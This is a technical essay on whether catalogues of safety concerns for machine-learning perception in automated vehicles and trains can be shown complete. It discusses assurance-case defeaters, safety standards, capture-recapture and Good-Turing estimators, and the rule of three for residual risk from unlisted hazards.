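Each of the eight hazards for which Schnitzer and colleagues cite the 2020 paper also has at least one source without a Bosch author. For wrong labels, that source is a study of how labelling errors affect the classification of earthquake damage. The study is good evidence that wrong labels cause trouble well beyond driving, but it doesn't help establish whether the list is missing other hazards.

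Lists derived from the same earlier list may also share its omissions, though later authors can fix them. Schnitzer and colleagues had also read other works, so their 24 hazards include poor model design choices, which the 2020 list left out. Differences between related lists are therefore more informative than the entries they share.

Agreement would be more convincing if the teams had different backgrounds, used no common sources and analysed the same system. The two hospital workshops came fairly close to meeting these conditions, and fewer than half of the risks on each list appeared on the other.

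### Sources that add nothing new

Saturation is a reasonable point to stop collecting entries, but it is weak evidence that nothing is missing. A concern that one source in fifty mentions has about an 82% chance of being absent from the next ten sources. How often sources mention a concern also has little to do with how much harm it can cause.

Saturation also depends on the kind of source and how broad the entries are, as Humbatova and colleagues' study of deep-learning faults showed. Researchers who rely on saturation should therefore report how many new entries each source added, the order in which they consulted the sources, and their rule for deciding that two problems were the same. Readers can then tell whether the sources stopped yielding new problems or the entries just became broader.

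### Reviewers who look for defeaters

A team can also invite people to attack its list and then answer every objection. In eliminative argumentation, the team builds its whole safety case this way. It collects reasons why the system might be unsafe and tries to refute each one, instead of collecting support for the claim that the system is safe.

*Assurance 2.0* (2020) presents a framework that keeps the positive argument but adds a systematic search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. One motive was that conventional safety cases had worked poorly for autonomous systems based on machine learning. The framework lets a reviewer attach a doubt, even one as vague as "I think there's something missing here", to any part of the argument. The affected claim then counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the claim that the system is safe. Barrett and colleagues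 add that any probability previously assigned to those claims is meaningless until the team resolves the doubt.

The team has three options:

- It can refute the doubt by showing that the supposed gap does not exist.
- If the reviewer is right, it can change the safety case and perhaps the system.
- It can accept the doubt as a residual risk, with a written justification that the risk is small enough.

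To refute a doubt about whether the list is complete, the team would have to prove that nothing is missing. To accept the doubt as a residual risk, it needs only the weaker premise that any missing concerns add little risk. A vague doubt is enough to expose the unstated premise, but the team needs evidence to accept that premise responsibly.

Goodenough and colleagues also propose expressing confidence as i|n ("i out of n"), where n is the number of reasons for doubt that reviewers have identified and i is the number the team has eliminated. In the keypad example, the claim that the markings are unambiguous rests partly on logs that show no user errors. Reviewers ask whether there were enough trials, whether the users were typical and whether they worked in typical conditions. The team can answer only the first doubt. Across all the evidence for the claim, the team has eliminated four of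 six doubts, so its confidence is 4|6.

The notation is a weak measure of completeness because it leaves out doubts the team never thought of. A team that thinks of two doubts and removes both scores 2|2, which counts as total confidence, while a team that thinks of 40 and removes 38 scores 38|40, though it has probably done better work. Goodenough and colleagues say that i|n is not a fraction and that readers should look at the remaining doubts, but the first team still looks better by that standard, because it has none left and the second has two. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) also notes that the method does not define how much confidence should grow when a team removes a doubt.

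Challenge is nevertheless the most promising of the five arguments, because reviewers can question the categories, the grid and the choice of sources, which the other arguments assume are sound. Its strength depends on how the search was done, and reviewers who helped write the list will probably overlook the same things again. A useful record would state who looked for defeaters, how long they spent, what methods they used and what they found, including objections they later withdrew. A review that found several serious gaps and led to changes is more reassuring than a short review that found nothing.

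The search for missing concerns has no natural end. Bloomfield and colleagues aim for confidence so well founded that no credible new information would change the judgement, but they acknowledge that nobody can declare a hazard analysis perfect. Goodenough and colleagues accept that people can always raise another doubt, and stop when further doubts are no longer credible. This is sensible, but people decide what is credible using the same knowledge that produced the list. For example, Cruise employees considered the events of the San Francisco crash unrealistic even after they had happened.

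### The catch-all entry

A team can make any list of concerns complete by adding the entry "anything else that could go wrong". But to claim that every listed concern is under control, the team must then show that everything it has not thought of is under control too, so the difficult part of the argument remains.

Real catalogues contain milder versions, such as the 2020 entry on unknown behaviour in rare critical situations. The entry covers a very wide range of scenarios, and Willers and colleagues explain that engineers can hardly identify in advance which situations are rare and critical for a network. They assign five of their ten mitigation approaches to this concern, including careful data collection, testing and regular updates. All five also address other concerns, so a team unaware of this one would probably plan the same work. The concern about labelling quality, by contrast,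 leads to a specific measure, written labelling guidelines.

A catch-all entry can still be worthwhile if the team treats it differently from the rest. The team can put one person in charge of unlisted problems, give that person a budget and require evidence that doesn't depend on naming the problems first, such as results from randomly chosen drives. But somebody might wrongly mark the entry as finished after a few extra tests, as if it were an ordinary one.

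### Claims of completeness in the train study

Schnitzer and colleagues combine several of these arguments in their study of a driverless regional train. Their method, the Landscape of AI Safety Concerns, is meant to demonstrate the absence of safety concerns, and they describe a comprehensive list of concerns as its foundation. They apply the method to three concerns about the track detector.

The method relies on completeness in at least four places:

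| What has to be complete | What the study provides |
|---|---|
| The list of concerns | Published lists, a review by AI, safety and domain experts, and a rule that teams add new concerns when they find them |
| The goals under each concern | A warning that breaking a concern down can lose information |
| The description of the operating conditions | An assumption that the ODD is properly defined, with a reference to other work on how to show this |
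| The conditions that the network must withstand | Six conditions derived from the ODD, and a search for unknown ones |

The team begins with the 24 hazards and removes those that do not apply. Some removals are easy to justify, such as dropping the entry on synthetic data when a project uses none. The list can improve over time because it is open to additions, but a finished safety case demonstrates only the absence of the concerns listed when the team wrote the case.

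#### Leaving out attacks

Removing deliberate attacks required more judgement. Schnitzer and colleagues count both altered pixels and misleading patterns in front of the camera as attacks. They did not test the track detector against either, because the project's risk analysis rated the likelihood of such an attack as negligible and because researchers still disagree about whether such testing and hardening is worthwhile.

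The likelihood of an attack is relevant, but the estimate can be challenged. Willers and colleagues warn that attackers can place a pattern in a vehicle's surroundings without breaking into the vehicle, which makes such attacks much easier to repeat. The argument about testing is weaker, because attacks are just as dangerous if engineers cannot reliably make a network resistant to them. Engineers may then need another safeguard, such as a second sensor.

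The power-grid study, which has the same lead author, also excludes attacks, arguing that an attacker would need extreme effort to get manipulated data into the system. This argument is more persuasive for electrical measurements than for a camera on a train running in an open environment.

The procedure for excluding attacks is better than the reasons given for excluding them. The method makes justifying the exclusion a separate requirement. The team must write down why resistance to attacks is unnecessary, and experts in safety, AI and the application must approve the argument. A later reviewer can therefore see what was left out and disagree. The team could improve the procedure by also stating what would make them reconsider, such as a reported attack on another railway.

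#### "Every" condition

For natural disturbances, the requirement is

PI(D_i) ≥ v_i for every condition i

where D_i is a set of images that shows condition i, PI is the network's performance score and v_i is the minimum score for that condition. "Every" refers only to the six conditions that the team identified, which it does not claim are complete.

Combinations of conditions are one likely gap. A network may perform well with droplets on the lens or in poor light, but not with both at once. Six conditions form 15 such pairs, and the requirement covers a pair only if the team defines it as a separate condition.

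To deal with conditions outside the list, the team searches for unknown conditions that could lower performance, which it calls a counterfactual analysis. The goal is to show that the network has no unknown weaknesses in its robustness, but the requirement is only that the network reach a minimum score on a set of images that the search produced. Conditions are no longer unknown once the search has produced them, so a good score shows that the network can handle what the team found, not that it has no other weaknesses. An accurate goal would be to show that the search found no further weaknesses, and its value would depend on how thorough the search was.

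#### A goal that was not enough

Schnitzer and colleagues also noticed that one of their own breakdowns was incomplete. For synthetic data, the obvious goal is that the network performs about equally well on real and synthetic images. They judged this insufficient because the result depends heavily on the chosen datasets, so they added a goal that the network should process both kinds of image in a similar way. Engineers check this by comparing the activity of the network's artificial neurons.

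The table would have looked just as complete with only the original goal. The paper does not claim that its metrics are sufficient, and it warns that fixed thresholds for a single component can create a false sense of confidence. It calls for a team of experts to discuss whether the evidence is adequate, so the method ultimately depends on experts challenging that evidence.

### Standards that do not require a complete list

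Under ISO 21448, developers can release a system without claiming to have found every problem. They first specify how much residual risk is acceptable; the standard's example is a limit of one accident per so many kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. They then evaluate the known scenarios and, separately, the residual risk from unknown hazardous ones. Both results are used in the recommendation on release. According to Abrecht and colleagues, monitoring after release is meant to check whether the estimate of residual risk was right and to find new risks as the world changes.

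This procedure closely follows the weaker premise. An unlisted concern can show up as a failure in a randomly chosen drive, so a low failure rate is evidence about both listed and unlisted concerns. However, the drives must resemble later use, and detecting very rare failures requires an enormous number of kilometres. Willers and colleagues consider it practically infeasible to cover every situation by driving alone and want developers to combine field tests with other methods.

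Monitoring finds a problem only after people on the road have been exposed to it, so it can correct an argument for release but not replace one. It may also miss failures that happen to cause no harm. If a network fails to detect a pedestrian but the car passes at a safe distance, the car may record nothing unusual. Companies can catch more of these failures by checking samples of ordinary drives with another sensor or a more powerful network.

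ISO/PAS 8800, the more recent document on AI in road vehicles, leaves more to each project. Slides by Critical Systems Labs quote it as stating that detailed requirements for achieving an acceptably low residual risk are not possible, so it concentrates on principles for building a project-specific argument. Its table of contents lists classes of root causes, but also safety analysis based on test results, field data collection and periodic re-evaluation of the argument. Working through the root causes would therefore cover only a small part of the document.

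UL 4600 relies more on lists. UL describes its approach as claim-based, with prescribed topics that every safety case must address. The standard's lists of prompts are meant to be non-exhaustive, and design teams are expected to add whatever else is relevant. The standard also describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable safety case.

None of the three standards therefore depends on a complete list. They do make assessment difficult, because an assessor can easily check whether a team has addressed a prescribed prompt but not whether it should have added another. A team that adds nothing may have searched carefully and found nothing, or may not have searched at all, so the assessor should ask for a record of the search.

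### Useful reminders or boxes to tick

An incomplete list can still be useful. Without one, each project would have to rediscover that nearly identical video frames can end up in both the training and the test data. Abrecht and colleagues catalogued concerns rather than remedies partly because concerns carry over from one project to another, while a remedy usually has to fit a particular system.

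A shared list also helps people divide the work and organise their evidence. The German research project on safe AI for automated driving used the 2020 concerns to structure its safety argument and develop remedies.

The objection is that engineers can end up working through a list instead of thinking about what it omits. An engineer who has an answer for all 24 hazards may feel no need to look for a twenty-fifth. Managers and assessors may encourage this, because a completed table is easier to check than a search for missing hazards. *Integrating confidence and assurance arguments* warns that developers may hide weaknesses to make a safety case look better, and that the case is only a "paper exercise" without challenges to its assumptions.

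Both effects are plausible, but the catalogue papers do not test which is larger. A direct test would give similar teams the same perception system, provide only some of them with a catalogue, and compare how many listed and unlisted problems each group finds. If the teams with the catalogue found more listed problems but fewer unlisted ones, box-ticking would be a real drawback.

Until somebody runs such a test, it seems best to use a catalogue late in the analysis. A team can first write down its own concerns, then compare them with the published list and investigate the differences. This way it can find catalogued concerns that it overlooked. Any concern that only the team listed may be specific to its system, or it may be missing from the catalogue, in which case the team should publish it.

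## Estimating how much is missing

If two teams separately list the safety concerns of the same system, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how many concerns both teams missed. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and later make a second catch. If the second catch contains half of the marked fish, it probably contains about half of all the fish.

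*Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces the method to Petersen, who devised it in 1896 to count fish migrating into the Limfjord, and to Lincoln, who devised it independently in 1930 while counting waterfowl. Webster and Kemp became interested in it through literature searches, where authors want to know how many relevant papers they have missed.

### A total from two lists

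Suppose one team finds 20 concerns, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's concerns. If it also found half of all the concerns there are, its 15 must be half of a total of 30:

N = n1 × n2 / m = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Here n1 and n2 are the lengths of the two lists, and m is the number of concerns on both. Together the lists contain 25 different concerns, so about five are missing from both. This estimate is reliable only if the teams did not influence each other and every concern was equally easy to find.

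Even then, the answer is very uncertain. Webster and Kemp worked out the average number of missed items exactly, treating every possible total as equally likely beforehand:

average number missed = (n1 − m + 1) × (n2 − m + 1) / (m − 2)

For the two teams, this gives an average of about eight missing concerns, with a standard deviation of about six. The average is higher than five because the true total could be far above 30 but cannot be below 25. This version of the formula suits teams that stop at a set number of concerns. If both teams instead try to find everything, very large totals become less likely, and the average falls to about seven.

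The simple formula also fails at the extremes. If the second list contains nothing new, it estimates that nothing is missing, although both teams may have overlooked the same concerns. If the lists have nothing in common, it divides by zero. Chapman's 1951 version adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result, so it always gives a finite answer (29.5 in this example). Webster and Kemp show that this answer can be much too low when the overlap is small.

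### Why the estimate can be too low or too high

Now suppose the second team read the first list before starting and took 14 of its 15 concerns from it. The estimate falls to 20 × 15 / 14, or about 21. The teams have found 21 different concerns, so almost nothing seems to be missing, even though they know no more about the system and have found four fewer concerns than in the previous example. Comparing catalogues derived from the 2020 Bosch list would give the same false reassurance.

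When biologists use baited traps, some animals come to like them, so marked animals return more often than unmarked ones (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*). Publication can have a similar effect on safety concerns, because later authors are more likely to list a concern they have already read about.

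The estimate is also too low when some concerns are much easier to find than others. Most teams will think of poor labels, but few may think of a recurrent network that keeps an old error in its memory. Both lists then include the obvious concerns, which increases the overlap, and omit the difficult ones.

Other problems make the estimate too high. If two teams describe the same concern in different words and nobody notices, the overlap looks too small. Dividing the work also reduces the overlap, because the teams examine different things. A perception team with 20 concerns and a security team with 15 might share only two, which would give an estimate of 150.

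Entries that are not real concerns also inflate the estimated total. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a study of links between parts of a computer-checked formalization of the Riemann hypothesis, shows how large this effect is when one list is complete and correct. Suppose there are 30 real concerns and one team finds them all, while the other team lists 20, of which only ten are real. The formula gives 30 × 20 / 10, or 60, which is twice the true number because half of the second list is wrong. Nobody has a complete list of safety concerns to check against, and establishing that a suggested concern is harmless can take months of testing.

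These errors can partly cancel out, so a plausible estimate is no evidence that the teams met the conditions.

### When teams analysed the same system

Comparisons of hazard analyses show how much their lists can differ. For example, Potts and colleagues ran a pair of workshops on a clinic for patients taking blood thinners. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) compares two analyses of a car's forward collision avoidance system. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with how each component could fail, whereas STPA starts with unsafe control actions.

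| Study | Found by each method | In common | Different hazards found | Estimated total (Chapman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potts and colleagues | 61 and 72 | About 23 | About 110 | 190 |
| Sulaman and colleagues | 21 and 22 | 13 | 30 | 35 |

Potts and colleagues calculated the figure of 190 themselves, counting each partial match between the lists as half a match. The same formula would give about 150 if partial matches counted as full ones, and nearly 260 if they were ignored. The number of missing risks would then range from about 45 to 140, depending only on how strictly the researchers compared the wording.

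Both workshops used the same diagram of the clinic's work, which gave some risks little chance of appearing on either list. An estimate based on the overlap cannot account for those risks. The diagram covered only tasks under the clinic's direct control. Earlier investigations had found that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between services, but these were largely absent from both lists. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, even though the clinic takes blood samples. One group asked whether patients understood their treatment, then set the question aside because it did not fit the procedure.

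The figure of 35 for the collision avoidance system is calculated from the paper's published counts and does not appear in the paper itself. It suggests that there were about five hazards neither method found, or about eight using Webster and Kemp's formula. The analyses were not entirely separate, because Sulaman carried out the STPA analysis and was also lead author of the comparison. Matching the hazards again required judgement, because some STPA hazards were broad enough to correspond to two FMEA hazards each.

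For a perception engineer, the more serious limitation is that neither analysis covers a detector that works as designed and still fails to recognise an obstacle. The FMEA entry on object detection lists software defects and failed devices as causes, and STPA adds communication errors and malfunctioning sensors. The estimate of 35 may be reasonable for the kinds of hazard the analysts considered, but a catalogue of safety concerns for a DNN would consist mostly of other kinds.

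Lists can also differ when teams use the same method. Shebl and colleagues studied two hospital teams that applied the same method to the same antibiotics, yet only a small number of risks appeared on both lists, according to Potts and colleagues. Although the lists differed so much, neither team listed omitted doses as a risk.

### Estimating defects in software documents

Software engineers have more experience with these estimates than compilers of catalogues do. Several inspectors read the same document, such as a list of requirements, and each records the defects they find. According to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, researchers introduced capture-recapture in 1992 to estimate how many defects the inspectors had missed, so that a team could decide whether to inspect the document again.

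Briand and colleagues tested the method on inspections of requirements documents by comparing its estimates with the actual number of defects. They examined four models. The simplest assumes that all inspectors are equally good and all defects equally hard to find. The second lets inspectors differ in skill, the third lets defects differ in difficulty, and the fourth allows both. Overall, the estimates were too low. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the models was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low.

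They recommend the model in which some defects are harder to find than others, and an estimator called the jackknife. Its simplest form estimates the total as the number of different defects found, plus nearly one for each defect that only one inspector found. They also tried correcting the estimates using errors from earlier inspections, but the data confirmed their theoretical doubts about this.

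Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, likewise attribute underestimates to assumptions that software development does not fully meet. They had more success when they filtered the data and applied a correction factor based on experience. A team needs past inspections with known results to set such a factor, but nobody knows the complete set of safety concerns for any perception system.

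Inspectors may also be good at judging how much they have missed. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which inspectors estimated how much they had found, with a median error of zero. They still want an objective criterion as well, because outsiders cannot see how an inspector arrived at an estimate.

It is easier to estimate how much is missing from an inspection than from a catalogue, for two reasons. The number of defects in a document stays fixed during an inspection, but new network designs can add safety concerns between one catalogue and the next. Inspectors can also work separately on the same text, while catalogue authors usually read each other's work. If the method underestimates even for inspections, a low estimate for a catalogue deserves little trust.

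### A calculation for the 24 AI hazards

With three or more lists or sources, researchers can estimate how many concerns are missing from the number that appear in only one or two of them. If many concerns appear in only one source, further sources would probably add new ones. The search seems nearly complete when almost every concern appears in several sources.

Two estimators make this idea precise. In a simplified form, Chao2 estimates the total number of entries as

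S + f1² / (2 × f2)

where S is the number of entries found, f1 is the number with exactly one source and f2 is the number with exactly two. The result is a lower bound, because entries that are very hard to find leave hardly any trace in f1 and f2.

Good-Turing estimates something different, namely the chance that the next observation will be of a kind nobody has seen yet:

f1 / n

where n is the total number of observations. According to *STADS* (2018), Alan Turing developed the approach while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War.

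The 24 AI hazards that Schnitzer and colleagues compiled in 2023 come with a table of sources. Two hazards have one source, sixteen have two, and the other six have three or four, which makes 55 citations in all. The following figures are calculated here from that table and do not appear in the Siemens paper:

| Estimator | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chao2 (simplified) | 24 + 2² / (2 × 16) | About 24.1 hazards |
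| Good-Turing | 2 / 55 | About 3.6% unseen |

Taken at face value, the estimates suggest that the list is practically complete. Chao2 estimates that only about an eighth of a hazard is missing, and only one in 28 further citations would concern a new hazard. Even the simplest jackknife puts the total at only about 26.

None of these results is credible, because the citations are not a random sample. Schnitzer and colleagues chose references to support each entry, and for most hazards they apparently considered two enough. Any hazard they read about but rejected is absent.

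A small change in citation habits would have produced very different estimates. If the team had cited one source instead of two for eight of the sixteen hazards that had two, the list of hazards would be the same, but ten would have one source and eight would have two. The Chao2 estimate would then be about 30 hazards, and the Good-Turing estimate of the unseen share would be 10/47, or 21%.

A later list with the same lead author also contradicts the estimate. Its 40 risk sources, which Schnitzer and colleagues derived from the EU AI Act, include automation bias and bias that reinforces itself through feedback loops, neither of which is among the first list's 24 hazards. Automation bias was within the first list's scope, because the power-grid system that shaped that list raises an alert and leaves the decision to a person, who could rely on it too much. The list's nearest entries, on the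 degree of automation and on transparency to users, do not mention such over-reliance.

The study of the AI Act came closer to producing suitable data, because its four raters labelled the risks separately. However, the published list gives only the articles each entry came from, not how many raters named it. With those counts, a reader could estimate how many risks all four raters missed, but the estimate would cover only risks that people with the raters' background could find in those articles.

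A team that wants a usable estimate should therefore plan for it before compiling its list. At least four people could write down concerns without consulting a catalogue or one another. The team would then keep a table with a row for each concern and a column for each person, and record how it matched differently worded entries. Keeping this table takes little effort, but nobody can reliably reconstruct it after the team has merged everyone's ideas in a workshop.

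### Random inputs and driving data

These estimators work better when a machine does the sampling. In fuzzing, a program tests software for errors by generating large numbers of inputs. In *STADS*, Böhme treats this as a search for species. A species could be a part of the code that an input causes to run, and one input can belong to several species. If five species have each appeared exactly once in a million inputs, the chance that the next input reveals a new one is about five in a million.

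*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if no input has exposed an error, the Good-Turing estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input will. An error would be a new discovery, so it cannot be more likely than new discoveries of all kinds together. Engineers can extrapolate how far this limit would fall if they generated more inputs.

The estimate holds for inputs generated in the same way as before. An attacker who chooses inputs deliberately could find an error much sooner. Still, engineers control the sampling process in fuzzing and can repeat it millions of times, which is not possible with the citation table.

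*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good-Turing to the conditions in which people use a machine-learning system. It covers sensing on small devices rather than in cars. Engineers define operating states, which take the place of species, and estimate how much of the system's use will fall in states with too little data for reliable results. This is more useful than counting only states with no data, because a network whose training data includes just one image of a snow-covered wheelchair has hardly learned to recognise one.

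The estimate depends on how engineers define the states. If "night" is a single state, a few drives may seem to cover it. Dividing it into wet and dry roads, lit and unlit streets, and different distances will reveal many gaps. *Blind-Spot Mass* treats this as a trade-off, since finer states describe the system's use better but leave less data for each.

For automated driving, coverage often means the share of a fixed list that appears in the data. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) defines 21 driving behaviours and proposes, as future work, labelling recorded drives by behaviour and driving conditions. Such a score would help find behaviours that a fleet has rarely practised. But it would stay at 100% even if a fleet that had covered all 21 encountered a situation that required a 22nd.

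Engineers could instead apply Good-Turing to newly discovered triggering conditions. Suppose they investigate every perception failure in 10 million km of driving and find 40 kinds of triggering condition, 25 of which occurred only once. They should expect about 2.5 new kinds in the next million km. If the rate stays that high as the fleet keeps driving, the list is still far from covering what the cars encounter.

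An estimate does not identify the missing conditions. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) argues that earlier work on measuring residual risk did little to help engineers find and model new factors. It proposes that when data contradict a hypothesis, engineers should add a new triggering condition to their model instead of simply rejecting the hypothesis. The two approaches work well together, because engineers can use the estimate to decide whether to keep looking and then search for new conditions among the unexplained failures.

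### The number of missing concerns and their risk

A catalogue with one missing concern can be more dangerous than a catalogue with fifty. The risk from unlisted concerns depends on how often each causes a failure and how much harm follows:

R_unlisted = Σ (rate of failures from concern i × average harm per failure)

Chao2 estimates only the number of terms in the sum. Good-Turing comes closer to estimating risk because it weights events by frequency, but it gives a brief false alarm and an undetected pedestrian the same weight if they are equally common.

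The two workshops on the blood-thinner clinic give little evidence that different teams agree on the most dangerous entries. The longer workshop gave twelve of its risks the highest rating and recommended analysing them further. None of the twelve had a full match on the other list, and seven had no match at all. One of the seven was recording the wrong dose of a blood thinner. Two lists from one clinic are limited evidence, but they suggest that researchers should report the overlap separately for severe risks.

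Engineers can also estimate the risk without counting concerns. They can drive the system in normal conditions and record every failure that no listed concern explains. If the rate of such failures is λ per kilometre, and failures occur independently, the chance of seeing none in D kilometres is

e^(−λD)

This chance falls to 5% when λD is about 3. If a fleet drives D kilometres without such a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3/D. This is the rule of three. For 10 million km without a failure, the limit is

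3 / 10 million km = 0.3 per million km

One failure in the same distance would raise the limit to about 0.47 per million km. The limit covers all unlisted causes together, however many there are, so it is direct evidence for the weaker premise that unlisted concerns add little risk.

But 10 million km is not much driving for estimating the rate of rare, serious events. The company that accepts ten serious crashes per billion kilometres and expects six from listed concerns has four left for unlisted ones. If its cars have driven 10 million km without a serious crash from an unlisted cause, the rule gives an upper limit of 300 per billion, which is 75 times too high. The company would need 750 million km without such a crash to bring the limit down to four. In the train study, Schnitzer and colleagues describe the number of test samples needed for a statistically significant estimate as impractically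 high.

Counting less serious failures gives an answer sooner because they happen more often. But the team then has to notice these failures and estimate how often they lead to a crash, which is hard to do for a cause it has not identified. If its checks catch only half of the failures, 10 million km without a recorded failure supports an upper limit of 0.6 failures per million km instead of 0.3.

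### New software and new roads

The limit applies only to the software version that drove those kilometres, because a retrained detector may miss an object that the earlier version recognised. A newly released version has no kilometres from which to calculate a limit. If the current version drove only 4 million of the 10 million km, the limit calculated from its own driving is 0.75 per million km.

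Some evidence from earlier driving still applies after an update. If developers change only the software for the car's indicators, most of the evidence about pedestrian detection should carry over. If they retrain the detector, they can run it on old recordings and look for new failures. This works fairly well for a detector on its own, but the recordings show only what the cameras saw while the old version was driving. A team combining the records of several versions should therefore explain why the changes could not have introduced new failures, rather than just add up the kilometres.

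New driving conditions cause a similar problem. Suppose only 200,000 of the 10 million km were in snow. The rule of three then gives a limit of 15 failures per million km in snow. If the company expands to a city where a fifth of all driving is in snow, failures in snow alone could reach three per million km overall. That is ten times the limit for the original mixture, even though the software is the same and has never failed. For an entirely new condition, such as driving on the left, the earlier kilometres set no limit unless engineers can show that the difference does not matter to the network.

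The kilometres must also be reasonably independent. A thousand trips along the same street on the same sunny day mostly repeat one test, so they should count for much less than a thousand trips on different streets and dates.

### When most failures have rare causes

Two systems can have the same failure rate but differ greatly in how much they improve when one cause is fixed. Suppose unlisted concerns cause each system to fail once in 10 million km on average. In the first system, a single triggering condition causes all of these failures. In the second, a thousand conditions each cause one failure in 10 billion km. The second system's failure distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that rare causes together account for much of the total.

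Both systems have a 37% chance of completing 10 million km without a failure, and the rule of three gives the same bound for both. After a failure, engineers who find and fix the cause remove all of the risk in the first system but only a thousandth of it in the second, where the next failure will almost certainly have a different cause. Engineers can therefore keep adding to the second system's list of known conditions while making the car hardly any safer.

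*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) objects on these grounds to relying on the search for triggering conditions that ISO 21448 prescribes. If the tail is heavy, finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios may cost more than any company can afford, even if all the evidence about known hazards suggests that the car is safe enough. In that case, remedies that do not depend on knowing the cause, such as a second type of sensor or a lower speed, are more promising than adding entries to a catalogue.

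The amount of harm can also have a heavy tail, meaning that one rare event could injure dozens of people. A company then cannot estimate the expected harm well from a limit on the number of failures. For instance, a power cut that switches off every traffic light in a city could affect a whole fleet at once. The fleet might have driven hundreds of millions of kilometres without encountering such a power cut, and those kilometres would count as a single observation of a city with working lights. Engineers have to examine such events through simulation or deliberate tests.

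*Positive Trust Balance* treats monitoring in the field as essential, alongside improvement during development, because some failures have rare causes. A large fleet collects evidence much faster than a test programme. A fleet driving 50 million km a month would cover 750 million km in 15 months, but the full distance would count as evidence only if the company left the relevant software unchanged throughout or could show that its updates had not introduced new failures.
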